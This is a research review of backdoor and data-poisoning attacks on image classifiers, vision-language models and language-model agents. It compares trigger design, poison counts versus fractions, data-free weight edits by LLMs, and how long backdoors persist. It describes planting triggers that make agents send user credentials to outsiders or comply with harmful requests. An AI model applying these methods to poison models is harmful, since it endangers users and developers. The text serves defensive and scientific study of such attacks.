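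Two studies of ordinary fine-tuning, without backdoors, have also tested whether changes on one kind of input predict damage on another. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) trained a small network on images of handwritten digits and clothing, then fine-tuned it only on a digit task. The KL divergence from the original model on digits explained 96% of the variation in accuracy lost on clothing. In language models, divergence on the new task explained 71% of the variation in forgetting. But *Retaining by Doing* (2025) found a correlation of only 0.52 between divergence and forgetting, and some models that diverged more forgot less.

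Lv and colleagues showed that matching outputs on substitute data can keep accuracy within about two points on several kinds of task. Some of their substitutes were fairly close to the original data, such as other faces for face recognition, so the results are weaker evidence that unrelated data would work. There is no general guarantee. Learning theory can bound a classifier's error on one kind of data by its error on another, but the bound includes a term for how much the two differ. The attacker cannot estimate that term, because doing so takes samples of both kinds and the attacker has only one.

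### Later methods

Lyu, Yao and colleagues (2024) used a similar approach in *Backdooring Vision-Language Models with Out-Of-Distribution Data* on models that describe images or answer questions about them. Their backdoor inserted a fixed phrase into the output. They took 3,000 clean image–text pairs from a different dataset than the one used for testing and made a poisoned copy of each, so the data were new to the model but still suited to its task.

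The training loss included the KL divergence from the original model on clean inputs. Adding this term to ordinary training without adjusting the loss weights reduced attack success from 99.9% to zero. The full method, which also adjusted the balance between clean and poisoned data during training and included a term to keep triggered captions faithful to the image, restored attack success to 99.9%.

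Clean captioning performance barely changed. A standard score for agreement with human captions rose from 113.5 to 115.0 on one dataset and changed by −2.2 and +0.4 on two others. Question answering scores fell more, from 45.0 to 39.4 on one dataset and from 66.1 to 60.9 on another. On the first question answering dataset, two simpler attacks preserved clean performance slightly better, so the method's advantage in captioning did not carry over.

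Other methods avoid training. *Data Free Backdoor Attacks* (2024) describes changing a few of a classifier's parameters directly and reports 100% attack success with "negligible classification loss".

Wang, Lu and Li (2026), in *Can LLMs Write Backdoors?*, asked five large language models to edit the weights of three other networks. The editors had no task data and could not run the network they were editing or calculate gradients. The most successful, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, had a 100% attack success rate on all three. Clean accuracy stayed at 94.99% on handwritten digits, where GPT-6 Astra changed only six weights. It fell from 94.79% to 94.50% for a language model that classified news, and from 91.96% to 90.53% for a CIFAR-10 classifier. Fine-tuning the same CIFAR-10 classifier on poisoned original data gave 90.67%, so the lack of data lowered clean accuracy by only 0.14 percentage points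 in that case.

The other editors did worse. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash changed fewer weights than GPT-6 Astra and also achieved 100% attack success on CIFAR-10, but it reduced clean accuracy to 69.47%. None of the other four produced a working backdoor in the news classifier, and two of them lowered its accuracy by at least 14 points. Wang and colleagues did not measure how often repeated attempts would succeed.

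In *Autonomous Parameter Surgery*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave a DeepSeek model more help by letting it use a small set of labelled reviews and test its edits as it went. The DeepSeek model edited language models using either film or business reviews, and the researchers then tested each edited model on both kinds. On the kind not used for editing, attack success averaged 97.6% and clean accuracy rose by an average of 0.22 points.

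A model can keep its average clean accuracy and still make more errors on some inputs. One model edited with business reviews had exactly the same clean accuracy on film reviews as before. But on film reviews with a marker similar to the trigger, its error rate for one class rose by 17 points, compared with 11 points on business reviews. The editor had tested similar markers only on business reviews, and the protection it achieved there carried over only partly to film reviews.

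## Does it matter which inputs carry the trigger?

Lv and colleagues put their trigger on portraits of celebrities, and it then worked on photographs of objects and animals. They think almost any images would have worked. But other researchers found that a backdoor became much less reliable when they added the trigger to the wrong images.

### The argument that any content will do

The argument of Lv and colleagues has four steps:

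1. Every poisoned example has both the trigger and the target label, so the trigger predicts the label.
2. The rest of the image changes from one poisoned example to the next while the label stays the same, so it doesn't help to predict the label.
3. Training therefore makes the network rely on the trigger and treat the rest of the image as noise.
4. One kind of noise is as good as another, so images unrelated to the task will serve.

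The first step is true by construction. The second depends on the images. Portraits, for example, vary but all contain a face. The third is doubtful, and Lv and colleagues say only that the network "might" treat the content as noise.

Suppose that in the invented dataset of cats, dogs and birds, all 50 patched photographs show cats. Both "a patch means bird" and the narrower rule "a patch on a cat means bird" then fit every training example. A network that learned the general rule would have an attack success rate of 100% on a test set of 100 patched cats and 100 patched dogs, and one that learned the narrower rule would have 50%. If the patched training photographs also included dogs, the narrower rule would no longer fit.

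Lv and colleagues tested the argument on two ImageNet classifiers by adding the trigger to three kinds of image: 5,000 ImageNet photographs, celebrity portraits, and composites of four portraits each.

| Images used for fine-tuning | ViT, clean accuracy | ViT, attack success | VGG16, clean accuracy | VGG16, attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet photographs | 80.54% | 99.95% | 70.47% | 100.00% |
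| Portraits | 79.74% | 100.00% | 69.87% | 99.31% |
| Composites of portraits | 80.22% | 100.00% | 70.16% | 99.02% |

Although the paper's main results give the last row's clean accuracies for portraits, the attack success rates are at least 99% either way. But with every rate so close to 100%, the test was unlikely to reveal a small advantage for one kind of image. The trigger was also large, covering 6.25% of the image.

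### Smaller triggers

Their CIFAR-10 experiments are more informative because they tried smaller triggers. They also measured attack success both on new substitute images from CIFAR-100, which resemble the ones used for fine-tuning, and on images from CIFAR-10 itself.

| Trigger size, in pixels | Fine-tuned on substitutes, tested on substitutes | Fine-tuned on substitutes, tested on CIFAR-10 | *BadNets* training on CIFAR-10, tested on CIFAR-10 |
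|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 4 | 74.16% | 51.97% | 95.27% |
| 5 × 5 | 92.34% | 86.79% | 98.22% |
| 6 × 6 | 95.98% | 91.02% | 99.47% |
| 8 × 8 | 99.34% | 99.71% | 99.89% |

The second and third columns describe the same models and triggers, and only the images behind the trigger differ. The smallest trigger worked 22 percentage points less often on CIFAR-10 images than on the substitutes, so the networks did not treat the images as noise. The original classifier's bias can't explain this gap, because it gave the target label slightly more often on triggered CIFAR-10 images (10.3%) than on triggered substitutes (6.3%).

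Even the largest trigger usually worked better on substitutes. In six other tests, Lv and colleagues changed the poison fraction or fine-tuned more layers, and attack success was three to four points higher on substitutes in all six. The 99.71% in the table came from their best configuration.

So the third step of the argument is roughly right for a large patch but clearly wrong for a small one. CIFAR-100 and CIFAR-10 are similar collections of small photographs, so even a modest change in image content made a difference.

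### Poisoning only part of the data

Li and colleagues tested what happens when an attacker can access only some of the training data. They trained VGG-16 on CIFAR-10 with three kinds of trigger. The first was a 2 × 2 pixel patch. The second was an ordinary image blended into the whole photograph so that it contributed 15% of each pixel's value. The third was a noise pattern optimised on a clean model, which an attacker with limited data would not normally have.

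They limited the attacker in three ways. In the first experiment, the attacker poisoned fewer images, drawn from every class. In the second, the attacker always poisoned 1,000 images, but from fewer classes, down to one. In the third, some or all of the poisoned images came from ImageNet instead of CIFAR-10, while the test images still came from CIFAR-10. Attack success fell in all three experiments, usually most for the blended image.

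Taking the poisoned images from another dataset weakened the backdoor less than taking them from a single class. A thousand poisoned ImageNet photographs consistently produced a more reliable backdoor than a thousand from one CIFAR-10 class, even though the CIFAR-10 photographs came from the same collection as the test images. Li and colleagues conclude that the variety of the poisoned images matters, though they didn't vary it separately from other factors. Their conclusion is consistent with the example of the patched cats, where a narrow rule fits the data only if all the patched images have something in common.

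The CIFAR-10 results appear only as curves, but the results for a smaller set of satellite photographs with 21 classes include exact figures. With 5% of the data poisoned, taking the poisoned images from one class instead of all classes lowered attack success from 91.6% to 69.2% for the patch and from 79.8% to 32.9% for the blended image.

### Entanglement

Li and colleagues attribute these losses to entanglement, in which the network uses both the trigger and the ordinary content of poisoned images to predict the target label. For example, if the network learned the trigger together with the features of a frog, the trigger is weaker evidence for the target label when it appears on a truck. They support this explanation with three observations.

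The patch and the blended image worked about equally well when the attacker could use all the data, but the blended image did much worse under the restrictions. Li and colleagues explain that a blended image has edges, colours and textures like any other photograph, so it is harder for the network to separate from the content. A tiny patch of fixed colours looks less like anything in a natural image.

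The effect of the same number of poisoned images also depended on their class. Images from all classes worked best, followed by images from one class other than the target, and then images from the target class. When the poisoned images come from all classes, the test images contain the same kinds of content, but when they come from a single class, most test images do not. Images from the target class have the further disadvantage that their content already predicts the label.

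The last observation comes from heatmaps of the image regions that most influenced a backdoored network's predictions. The heatmaps differed substantially between images with the same trigger, but they should have highlighted the trigger each time if the network relied only on it. This is weak evidence, because such heatmaps are imprecise. When Lv and colleagues made similar heatmaps for a CIFAR-10 model, the highlighted region covered more than 30% of the trigger in only 44% of triggered images, although their trigger worked almost every time.

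Li and colleagues provided a better test with an experiment designed to improve the attack. They added faint noise to each poisoned image so that another model could no longer classify it correctly. If the network had been relying on the image's content, removing that content should make it rely more on the trigger.

For the satellite photographs, they first made the noise with CLIP, a general model trained on images and their captions. This noise barely helped. With poisoned images from one class, attack success went from 69.2% to 66.1% for the patch and from 32.9% to 33.8% for the blended image. They then used a version of CLIP trained further on satellite images, with the same limit on the strength of the noise, and attack success rose to 83.7% for the patch and 52.6% for the blended image.

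Noise of the same strength therefore helped only when it came from a model that could recognise the content well. This supports entanglement more directly than any of the three observations, but it doesn't explain the whole loss, because using all classes still gave better results after the erasure (95.2% for the patch and 90.4% for the blended image).

### Why the two results differ

The CIFAR-10 experiments in the two papers differ in at least five ways.

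| | Lv and colleagues | Li and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Patch covering 6.25% of the image | Patch covering 0.4%, or a pattern over the whole image |
| Poisoned images | About 190, from CIFAR-100 | 1,000 in most tests, from some CIFAR-10 classes or ImageNet |
| Passes through the data | Up to 900 | 70 |
| Starting point | Trained classifier | Probably random weights |
| Loss | Chosen by the attacker and adjusted during training | Ordinary |

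Trigger size is the best-supported explanation. Lv and colleagues varied it in their own experiments, and their 4 × 4 patch worked on only half of the CIFAR-10 images, even though it had four times the area of the patch Li and colleagues used. The kind of trigger also matters, as the blended image showed.

The number of poisoned images can't explain the difference, because Lv and colleagues used fewer. But they trained on those images for many more passes, and neither paper tests how much that helped.

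Control of the loss might matter because Lv and colleagues could keep increasing the weight on the backdoor until it worked. Their test of the ordinary *BadNets* approach on portraits doesn't establish whether the trigger would transfer from portraits under an ordinary loss. The trigger still worked almost every time, but clean accuracy fell to chance level, and a model that answered "hen", the target label, for every photograph would get much the same scores.

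Neither paper varies the model's initial weights while holding everything else fixed. A trained classifier already has features for recognising objects, so fine-tuning may only have to connect the trigger to the target label. But those features could also make it easier to learn a rule that combines the trigger with the content, so the direction of the effect is unclear.

The distance between the poisoned images and the test images doesn't by itself predict the result. Portraits are further from ImageNet photographs than one CIFAR-10 class is from another, but the portraits still worked. With a large trigger and a trained model, distance seems to matter little. Nobody has repeated the portrait experiment with a small patch, which would help show whether the same is true of small triggers.

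### When the content already predicts the label

Clean-label poisoning is a special case of poisoning one class, because all the poisoned images come from the target class. In *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*, Turner, Tsipras and Mądry explained that these attacks are weak because a network can already classify such images without the trigger.

The slope of the cross-entropy loss shows how large this effect can be. If $p_t$ is the probability that the network gives the target label and $s_t$ is that label's logit, then

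$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial s_t} = p_t - 1$$

Suppose the network recognises birds well and gives a patched bird a 99% probability of being a bird. The slope of the loss with respect to the "bird" logit is −0.01, so training barely raises that logit further. If the network gives a patched cat labelled "bird" a 1% probability of being a bird, the slope is −0.99, so the mislabelled cat pushes the network to learn the patch 99 times as strongly as the bird does.

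When training starts from random weights, the network can't recognise anything yet, and the two slopes are about equal. The patch can still gain influence before the network learns what birds look like, but the opportunity shrinks as training proceeds.

Zeng, Pan and colleagues (2022), in *NARCISSUS*, compared correct and incorrect labels using the same triggers and 25 poisoned images out of 50,000 in CIFAR-10. A patch trigger had 88.12% attack success with incorrect labels and 2.60% with correct ones. A blended-image trigger had 77.99% and 1.40%. Image content may explain part of this difference, because the mislabelled images, like the test images, came from classes other than the target. Li and colleagues' comparison between two single classes avoids this problem, and the target class still did worse.

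Removing the features that compete with the trigger makes the attack more successful. On CIFAR-100, the erasing noise raised clean-label attack success by 187% for the patch and 150% for the blended image, both relative to low starting values. Turner and colleagues had seen a similar effect with images altered to be harder to classify. Competition between the trigger and natural features is therefore one of the better-tested explanations in this area.

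An attacker can also overcome the competition by poisoning more of the target class, but this lowers clean accuracy. Zeng and colleagues found that three earlier clean-label methods exceeded 90% attack success when 70% of the target class carried the trigger. Accuracy on clean images of that class then fell from 94% to about 85%, while every other class stayed above 89%. Presumably the network relied on the trigger to recognise the class and did worse without it. Because CIFAR-10 has ten classes of equal size, a nine-point loss in one class lowers average accuracy by only 0.9 points.

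### A trigger that resembles the target class

Zeng and colleagues developed a trigger for an attacker who has images from the target class but none from the other classes in the training set. They searched for a pattern that made a classifier more confident that images of the target class belonged to that class, rather than choosing an arbitrary pattern. The victim's classifier was not available for this search, so they trained a stand-in on public images of other things and then briefly on images from the target class.

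For CIFAR-10, the target class was "bird", and 25 poisoned birds gave an attack success rate of 97.36% on images from the other nine classes. On a set of celebrity faces, three poisoned photographs of one person gave a rate of 99.89%. On Tiny-ImageNet, 50 poisoned images out of 100,000 gave 85.81%. Average clean accuracy stayed within 0.4 points of the clean model's in all three cases. The trigger was three times stronger at test time than in training, which raised these success rates.

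This result is hard to explain if the content of poisoned images determines where a backdoor works, because all the poisoned images came from one class and all the test images came from others. Zeng and colleagues argue that their trigger succeeded because it resembles the target class's natural features, so the trigger and those features support each other instead of competing. The trigger worked fairly well (85.88%) even when the stand-in model had been trained without any bird images, so it can't have depended on a precise representation of the class.

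However, they didn't test this explanation separately. Unlike the patch, their trigger also covers the whole image and came from an optimisation, and either property could have made the trigger easier to learn.

### A trigger designed without any images

A more recent method suggests that resemblance to the target class isn't necessary. *Checkerboard* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) derives its trigger from a general assumption about natural images, without training data or a stand-in model. It needs target-class images only to carry the finished trigger.

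They started from the idea that a trigger should stand out from the ways in which images normally vary. A change of 2 units is a fifth of a standard deviation if images vary with a standard deviation of 10 in that direction, but four standard deviations if it is 0.5. For a pattern $\delta$ of strength $\alpha$, they measure this by

$$\text{separability} = \frac{\alpha^2}{2}\, \delta^T \Sigma^{-1} \delta$$

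where $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of natural images, which describes how pixel values vary together. The attacker doesn't know $\Sigma$, but neighbouring pixels in photographs usually have similar brightness. Yang and colleagues therefore replaced the formula with one that, apart from a term favouring large values, adds up the squared differences between neighbouring pixels of the pattern:

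$$\sum_{\text{neighbours } i,j} (g_i - g_j)^2, \qquad -1 \le g_i \le 1$$

Each difference is largest when one pixel is 1 and its neighbour is −1. Only a checkerboard has this pattern for every pair of horizontal and vertical neighbours, so it gives the highest possible total.

On CIFAR-10, poisoning 20 images from the target class gave 95.72% attack success. Clean accuracy was 94.55%, compared with 94.14% for a clean model. The trigger changed each pixel by at most 10 out of 255 brightness levels in both training and testing. It had little effect on clean models, where attack success was at most 5.2% on all four datasets. Attack success averaged 93.04% over all ten CIFAR-10 classes as targets, so the result did not depend on one favorable target class.

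In the same comparison, the trigger of Zeng and colleagues had an attack success rate of only 0.53%. The conditions were less favourable than in their own tests, because the pattern was weaker and its strength wasn't increased at test time. But Zeng and colleagues had reported about 30% with a limit of only 2 brightness levels in training, so the results are hard to reconcile. The 0.53% figure isn't a reliable measure of how well their trigger works in general.

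Yang and colleagues also tested their explanation by comparing several patterns of the same maximum strength. The middle column below, which isn't in their paper, gives the share of neighbouring pixels with opposite signs. For these patterns, that share determines the score in the simplified formula.

| Pattern | Neighbours with opposite signs | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| Checkerboard | 100% | 95.72% |
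| Vertical stripes | 50% | 84.01% |
| Horizontal stripes | 50% | 58.44% |
| Checkerboard of 2 × 2 blocks | 48% | 33.93% |
| Random black and white pixels | About 50% | 4.15% |

The checkerboard did best, as the formula predicts. But the other four patterns have nearly the same score, and their attack success ranges from 4% to 84%, so something else must affect how easily a network learns a pattern. Regularity may be one factor, since an image network applies the same small filters across the whole image and can detect a repeating pattern with a single filter. This would explain why random pixels failed, but not why the two kinds of stripes differed.

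The original separability formula was a worse guide. When Yang and colleagues estimated $\Sigma$ from the full training set, the best pattern they found had an attack success rate of only 10.23%. When they searched only patterns that change all three colours equally, the best one looked much like a checkerboard and had a success rate of 93.48%. A network therefore does not necessarily learn a trigger just because it stands out statistically.

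The checkerboard trigger also worked when the victim started from a trained model. On 100 ImageNet classes, three networks already trained on ImageNet reached attack success rates of 79% to 85% after fine-tuning on poisoned data, compared with 84% for a different network trained from random weights. The comparison is rough because the architectures differ, but there is no sign that starting from a trained model greatly changes how well this trigger works.

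The images carrying the trigger may still matter. On the ImageNet classes, Yang and colleagues used a stronger pattern and poisoned 520 of the 1,300 images in the target class to reach 84%. On celebrity faces, they reached 100% by poisoning 20 of the 46,088 images in the target class. They suggest that a fine checkerboard is easier to learn on faces because the backgrounds are smoother. However, they did not test the effect of smoothness by itself, and the datasets also differ in resolution and number of classes.

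## Does the amount of clean data matter?

Enough clean examples might dilute even well-chosen poisoned examples until the network no longer learns the backdoor. Many researchers assumed something like this and described attacks by their poison fraction. *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that earlier work mostly used poison fractions of 5% or less, because an outside attacker can usually influence only a small part of the data.

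If a backdoor depends on poisoning a fixed fraction of the training data, larger language models should be harder to backdoor, because developers train them on more text. At the 0.1% reported in one earlier pretraining study, an attacker would need 260 million poisoned tokens in a training set of 260 billion. Souly and colleagues tested whether the number of poisoned samples matters instead.

### Pretraining with a fixed number of poisoned documents

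They trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters. They trained each size on about 20 tokens per parameter, a standard ratio for making good use of computing power. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on twice that amount, so the training sets ranged from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. For each of the eight combinations of model size and training set size, they tried 100, 250 and 500 poisoned documents, with three random seeds each.

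The attack aimed to make the model write gibberish when it saw the trigger. Each poisoned document started with ordinary text, followed by the trigger and several hundred random tokens. An attack counted as successful if the trigger raised the perplexity of the model's output by more than 50. Perplexity measures how unpredictable a text is. A value of 50 means that each token is as hard to predict as a choice among 50 equally likely ones.

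The attack failed with 100 documents, but with 250 the increase exceeded 200 at every model size. Those 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which is 0.0035% of the standard training set for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. Models of different sizes also learned the backdoor at similar points in training, particularly with 500 documents.

Comparing model sizes doesn't rule out dilution. The larger models had more clean data, but larger models also tend to need fewer examples to learn, so the two effects could have cancelled out. The runs with half and twice the usual data are a better test because the model size stays the same. Attack success was similar in those runs too, but they cover only a fourfold range of data and models of up to 2 billion parameters.

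### A second behaviour, and crowded batches

Souly and colleagues found a similar result when they added an English-to-German backdoor to Pythia, a model with 6.9 billion parameters, by resuming its pretraining. At poison fractions from 0.1% to 5%, attack success depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen.

Three Pythia checkpoints, from 35,000, 71,000 and 142,000 batches into the original training run, were also trained further on only poisoned examples. All three learned the backdoor well within four batches, so a fourfold difference in earlier clean training had little effect.

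Each batch held 1,024 examples, so this took about 4,000 poisoned examples, far more than 250. The model and the behaviour were different, but putting many poisoned examples in each batch probably also contributed. When poisoned examples made up more of each batch, the model had to see more of them to learn the backdoor. Five hundred poisoned examples change the weights only once if they are all in one batch, but contribute to 500 steps if they are spread over 500 batches. Souly and colleagues suggest that a model needs a certain number of successive steps on poisoned data, but they did not test this separately. Poisoned documents scattered at random through a large corpus would rarely share a batch.

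### Fine-tuning with up to 100,000 examples

Fine-tuning let Souly and colleagues test a wider range of clean data. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests unless the requests contained the trigger. They varied the total number of examples from 1,000 to 100,000 and found that attack success still depended mostly on the number of poisoned examples.

They also taught GPT-3.5-Turbo to answer in German after a trigger. Attack success passed 80% with 50 to 90 poisoned examples, whether the dataset had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples in total. Ninety examples are 9% of the smallest dataset and 0.09% of the largest.

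Dataset size did have a slight effect. For $\beta$ poisoned examples in a dataset of $n$, the GPT-3.5-Turbo results roughly followed

$$\text{ASR} \approx \left(\frac{2}{n}\right)^{0.9^{\beta}}$$

According to this formula, a dataset 100 times larger needs only about 17% more poisoned examples to reach 80%. But the formula underestimates the counts themselves, giving 32 for the smallest dataset and 37 for the largest, well below the observed 50 to 90, perhaps because the printed constants are rounded. Souly and colleagues found the formula with an automated search over possible equations, and warn that slightly different data could produce a different one.

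The learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, mattered much more. With 1,000 examples in total, a 16-fold higher learning rate reduced the number of poisoned examples needed from 90 to 20. The number needed is therefore nearly constant only for a given training procedure.

The kind of clean data also differed between the two experiments. In the Llama datasets, each poisoned example came with a contrast example, a harmful request without the trigger that the model should refuse. Only the number of harmless questions and answers varied independently. In the GPT-3.5-Turbo experiment, all the clean examples were ordinary questions answered in English, so they were contrast examples for the German backdoor. Neither kind of clean data weakened the backdoor much, but neither experiment tested datasets with more poisoned examples than contrast examples.

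The backdoors stayed specific to the trigger. One Llama model, fine-tuned on 1,000 examples of which 100 were poisoned, had 96% attack success, 100% clean accuracy and 93% near-trigger accuracy. Clean accuracy here covered only refusals of harmful requests. On 100 easy science questions, this model scored 75%, down from 95% before fine-tuning. Fine-tuning without poison lowered the score further, to 50%, so the poison wasn't the cause. The scores fell partly because the fine-tuned models explained their answers instead of choosing a letter.

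### Why a count might matter more than a fraction

The earlier approximation for small weight changes, $\delta \approx -\eta H^{-1} g^*$, seems to predict the opposite result, because $\eta$ is the ratio of poisoned to clean examples. But that formula describes the point where the two kinds of data balance each other, and training that goes through its data once may stop long before then.

A model with one weight can illustrate the difference. Suppose each poisoned example moves the weight by $a$, and each clean example pulls it back by a small fraction $c$ of its distance from the starting value. After $N$ poisoned examples mixed evenly with $M$ clean ones, the weight has moved by about

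$$d \approx N a \, \frac{1 - e^{-cM}}{cM}$$

If $cM$ is small, this is close to $Na$, so only the count $N$ matters. If $cM$ is large, it is close to $(a/c)(N/M)$, so the ratio $N/M$ matters.

For example, let $a = 0.01$, $N = 250$ and $c = 0.000001$. The weight moves by 2.50 with 1,000 clean examples and by 2.38 with 100,000, so the added clean data hardly dilutes the effect. With 10 million, the weight moves by 0.25, and doubling the clean data from there halves the movement.

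A rare trigger, such as the single word in the backdoor described earlier, should usually be closer to the first case because clean text seldom contains it. If this is right, a backdoor should also fade slowly when training continues on clean data alone.

### How backdoors fade

Backdoors faded slowly when pretraining continued on clean data. Souly and colleagues trained Pythia on five fully poisoned batches near the end of its original schedule, then on clean data for the remaining steps. Attack success declined roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of clean steps, and the backdoor still worked some of the time at the end. Near-trigger accuracy, which the poison had lowered, recovered quickly. Poisoning earlier in training may therefore leave a backdoor that is less reliable but more specific to its trigger.

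The way the poison was mixed in also affected how long the backdoor lasted. Three models had all reached almost 100% attack success, but their success rates fell at different speeds during further clean training. One model's rate fell faster than another's at first but was higher after 3,000 steps. Souly and colleagues drew no conclusion about the cause because they had only three models to compare.

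In fine-tuning, clean data had a stronger effect. When all the poisoned examples came first, training on about 100,000 clean examples afterwards reduced attack success almost to zero, however many poisoned examples there had been. Attacks succeeded much more often when the poisoned examples were mixed evenly through a dataset of that size.

The one-weight model doesn't easily explain both results. In the model, if later clean data undid 95% of the weight's movement, mixing the same amount of clean data in with the poisoned examples would roughly triple the number of poisoned examples needed. Souly and colleagues found only a small increase. Perhaps a backdoor stops working long before the weights return to their original values.

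The order of the data also mattered. Twenty poisoned examples at the start of fine-tuning left a backdoor that partly survived the clean data that followed, but 20 at the end had no effect. Using 100 or more at the end worked very well, unless the learning rate had fallen close to zero. Clean fine-tuning seems to have made the backdoor harder to learn, and Souly and colleagues have no good explanation for this.

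Clean data that directly oppose the target behaviour can weaken a backdoor much faster. Training backdoored GPT-3.5-Turbo models to answer German questions in English lowered attack success below 30% with about 100 examples. Similar training brought Pythia's attack success close to zero. The study did not test whether the gibberish backdoor created with 250 documents would survive the training that turns a pretrained model into an assistant.

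### More poisoned examples than clean ones

In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) studied a case that Souly and colleagues had left out, in which poisoned examples outnumber contrast examples. They used language-model agents, which carry out tasks by issuing commands. They fine-tuned the agents to issue an extra command, sending the user's credentials to an outsider, when the date in the instructions was in 2026. Each pair of training examples came from the same conversation. The benign copy had an earlier year, and the poisoned copy had 2026 and the extra command, so every benign example was a contrast example.

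Fine-tuned on 3,181 examples of each kind, Qwen3-4B issued the additional command in 99.6% of triggered conversations and 0.3% of untriggered ones. It chose the right command for ordinary requests 88.0% of the time, compared with 87.7% for a model fine-tuned only on the benign examples.

They then trained 161 versions of Qwen3-4B, with 25 to 3,181 poisoned examples and 795 to 3,181 benign ones. They considered the behaviour installed if attack success was at least 90%. No version trained on fewer than 750 poisoned examples reached this threshold, even when almost half of its data was poisoned. Installation became common at about 1,000 poisoned examples.

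| Poison fraction | Runs that installed the behaviour | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 0–15% | 0 of 18 | 0% |
| 15–25% | 2 of 29 | 7% |
| 25–35% | 22 of 48 | 46% |
| 35–45% | 6 of 17 | 35% |
| 45–55% | 12 of 25 | 48% |
| 55–65% | 17 of 20 | 85% |
| 65–100% | 4 of 4 | 100% |

Pallakonda and colleagues conclude that the number of poisoned examples matters and their fraction of the data does not, citing the dip in success rate at fractions of 35–45%. But the success rate otherwise rises with the fraction, partly because runs with a high fraction usually had more poisoned examples too. The number of poisoned examples varied more than 100-fold across runs, while the number of benign ones varied only fourfold.

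The minimum of about 750 is better evidence that the number of poisoned examples matters, but training length also varied. Each run went through its data twice, in batches of 32. With 750 poisoned examples, this took about 97 steps with 795 benign examples and 246 steps with 3,181. The poison may have failed when it made up 49% of the data partly because training was so short.

Chance also had a large effect. Four runs with 2,000 poisoned and 2,386 benign examples differed only in their random seeds, but their attack success rates were 23%, 89%, 99.6% and 99.7%. Their final training losses were almost identical, so someone watching the loss could not have told which runs had failed.

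### Benign data keep the behaviour conditional

Some models that met the 90% threshold did not have a backdoor in the usual sense, because they issued the additional command regardless of the year. When poisoned examples did not outnumber benign ones, 31 of the 36 models with the behaviour showed it on at most 2% of untriggered prompts. When poisoned examples were the majority, only 7 of 27 stayed within that limit.

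| Benign examples | Models with the behaviour | Of these, active on at most 2% of untriggered prompts | Median rate on untriggered prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 795 | 11 | 0 | 94% |
| 1,193 | 10 | 1 | 86% |
| 1,591 | 7 | 3 | 13% |
| 1,988 | 7 | 6 | 0.5% |
| 2,386 | 5 | 5 | 0.5% |
| 3,181 | 23 | 23 | 0.3% |

The number of benign examples may matter more than the ratio. Of the 35 models trained on at least 1,988 benign examples, 34 kept the behaviour almost entirely to triggered prompts, compared with 4 of the 28 models trained on fewer. This cut-off separates the models better than the ratio does, but it was chosen after the results were known.

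A likely explanation is that only the benign examples penalise a model for always issuing the additional command. The model would then need enough benign examples to learn that the year triggers the command, as well as enough poisoned examples to learn the command itself.

The fine-tuning experiments by Souly and colleagues always included at least as many contrast examples as poisoned ones, which may be why clean accuracy stayed high. So more clean data can make a backdoor harder to notice without making it less effective, and in some cases it even strengthens the backdoor.

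### Thresholds reported as fractions

Some results still appear to support a minimum fraction. In *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, Rando and Tramèr (2023) studied reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people choose the better of two responses, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and a language model then learns to write responses that earn high rewards. Rando and Tramèr simulated an annotator who added a trigger to some prompts and chose the more harmful response.

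Poisoning 0.5% of the comparisons, or 212 examples, was enough to corrupt the reward model. With the trigger present, it preferred the safer response in only about 40% of test pairs, compared with more than 70% for a clean model. But the final language model acquired the backdoor reliably only when about 5% of the comparisons were poisoned. The second stage is harder to influence because the attacker can't write the responses, so the language model has to produce harmful ones itself before the rewards can reinforce them.

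This experiment can't show whether the fraction or the number of poisoned examples matters, because the dataset had a fixed size and 5% always meant about 2,100 examples. Rando and Tramèr also found that less poison was enough when they trained for more passes through the data. More passes expose the model to poisoned examples more often without changing their fraction, which suggests that exposure mattered at least partly.

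Other published thresholds for the poison fraction vary widely. In *Test-Time Attention Purification for Backdoored Large Vision Language Models* (2026), three image triggers failed completely at 0.1%, but the attack still worked at 1%. *BackdoorVLM* (2025) reports image triggers that were weak at 1% but reliable at about 5%. In *Merging Triggers, Breaking Backdoors* (2026), most triggers for toxic responses were weak at 10%, and three of four exceeded 60% attack success at 20%. Raising the fraction to 30% helped little and considerably reduced clean accuracy. These results don't establish that attacks need a constant number of poisoned examples, because raising the fraction in a dataset of fixed size also raises that number.

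### The number needed is not universal

The number of poisoned examples needed also depends on the model and the behaviour. Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *ToxScreen*, fine-tuned backdoors into six models from four model families. The table shows the attack success of the strongest backdoor for each combination of model and behaviour.

| Target behaviour | Llama, 1B | Qwen, 4B | OLMo, 7B | Llama, 8B | Gemma, 12B | Llama, 70B |
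|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comply with harmful requests | 38% | 22% | 64% | 82% | 79% | 40% |
| Label harmful requests "safe" | 100% | 100% | 100% | 15% | 70% | 96% |
| Write in a negative tone | 83% | 85% | 5% | 71% | 75% | 8% |
| Be negative about one person | 95% | 63% | 92% | 97% | 55% | 100% |

There is no consistent trend with model size. The 8-billion-parameter Llama learned the first behaviour better than any other model but was the worst at learning the second. Some of this variation may come from training settings that suited certain models better.

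Hughes and colleagues poisoned 1%, 5% or 10% of small datasets, so their results don't separate the effect of the number of poisoned examples from the effect of their fraction. Many of the backdoors were reliable even though the models saw at most a few hundred poisoned examples, so the minimum of about 750 in *SilentCall* isn't general. The credentials backdoor may have needed more examples because the model had to distinguish 2026 from other recent years.

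How the loss uses the clean examples can also matter. Hughes and colleagues tried an anchoring penalty on a model's hidden layers and outputs. The average attack success rate for harmful requests fell from about 39% to 9%. The backdoor that produces a negative tone still succeeded about 68% of the time on average, excluding an 8-billion-parameter model whose general abilities collapsed under the penalty.

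### Poisoned pretraining and agents

Behaviours more complex than gibberish may need much more poisoned data, especially if they have to survive later training. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) trained models from scratch on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poisoned, then used only clean data to turn the models into agents that issue computer commands. The backdoor was meant to make the agents run a command chosen by the attacker.

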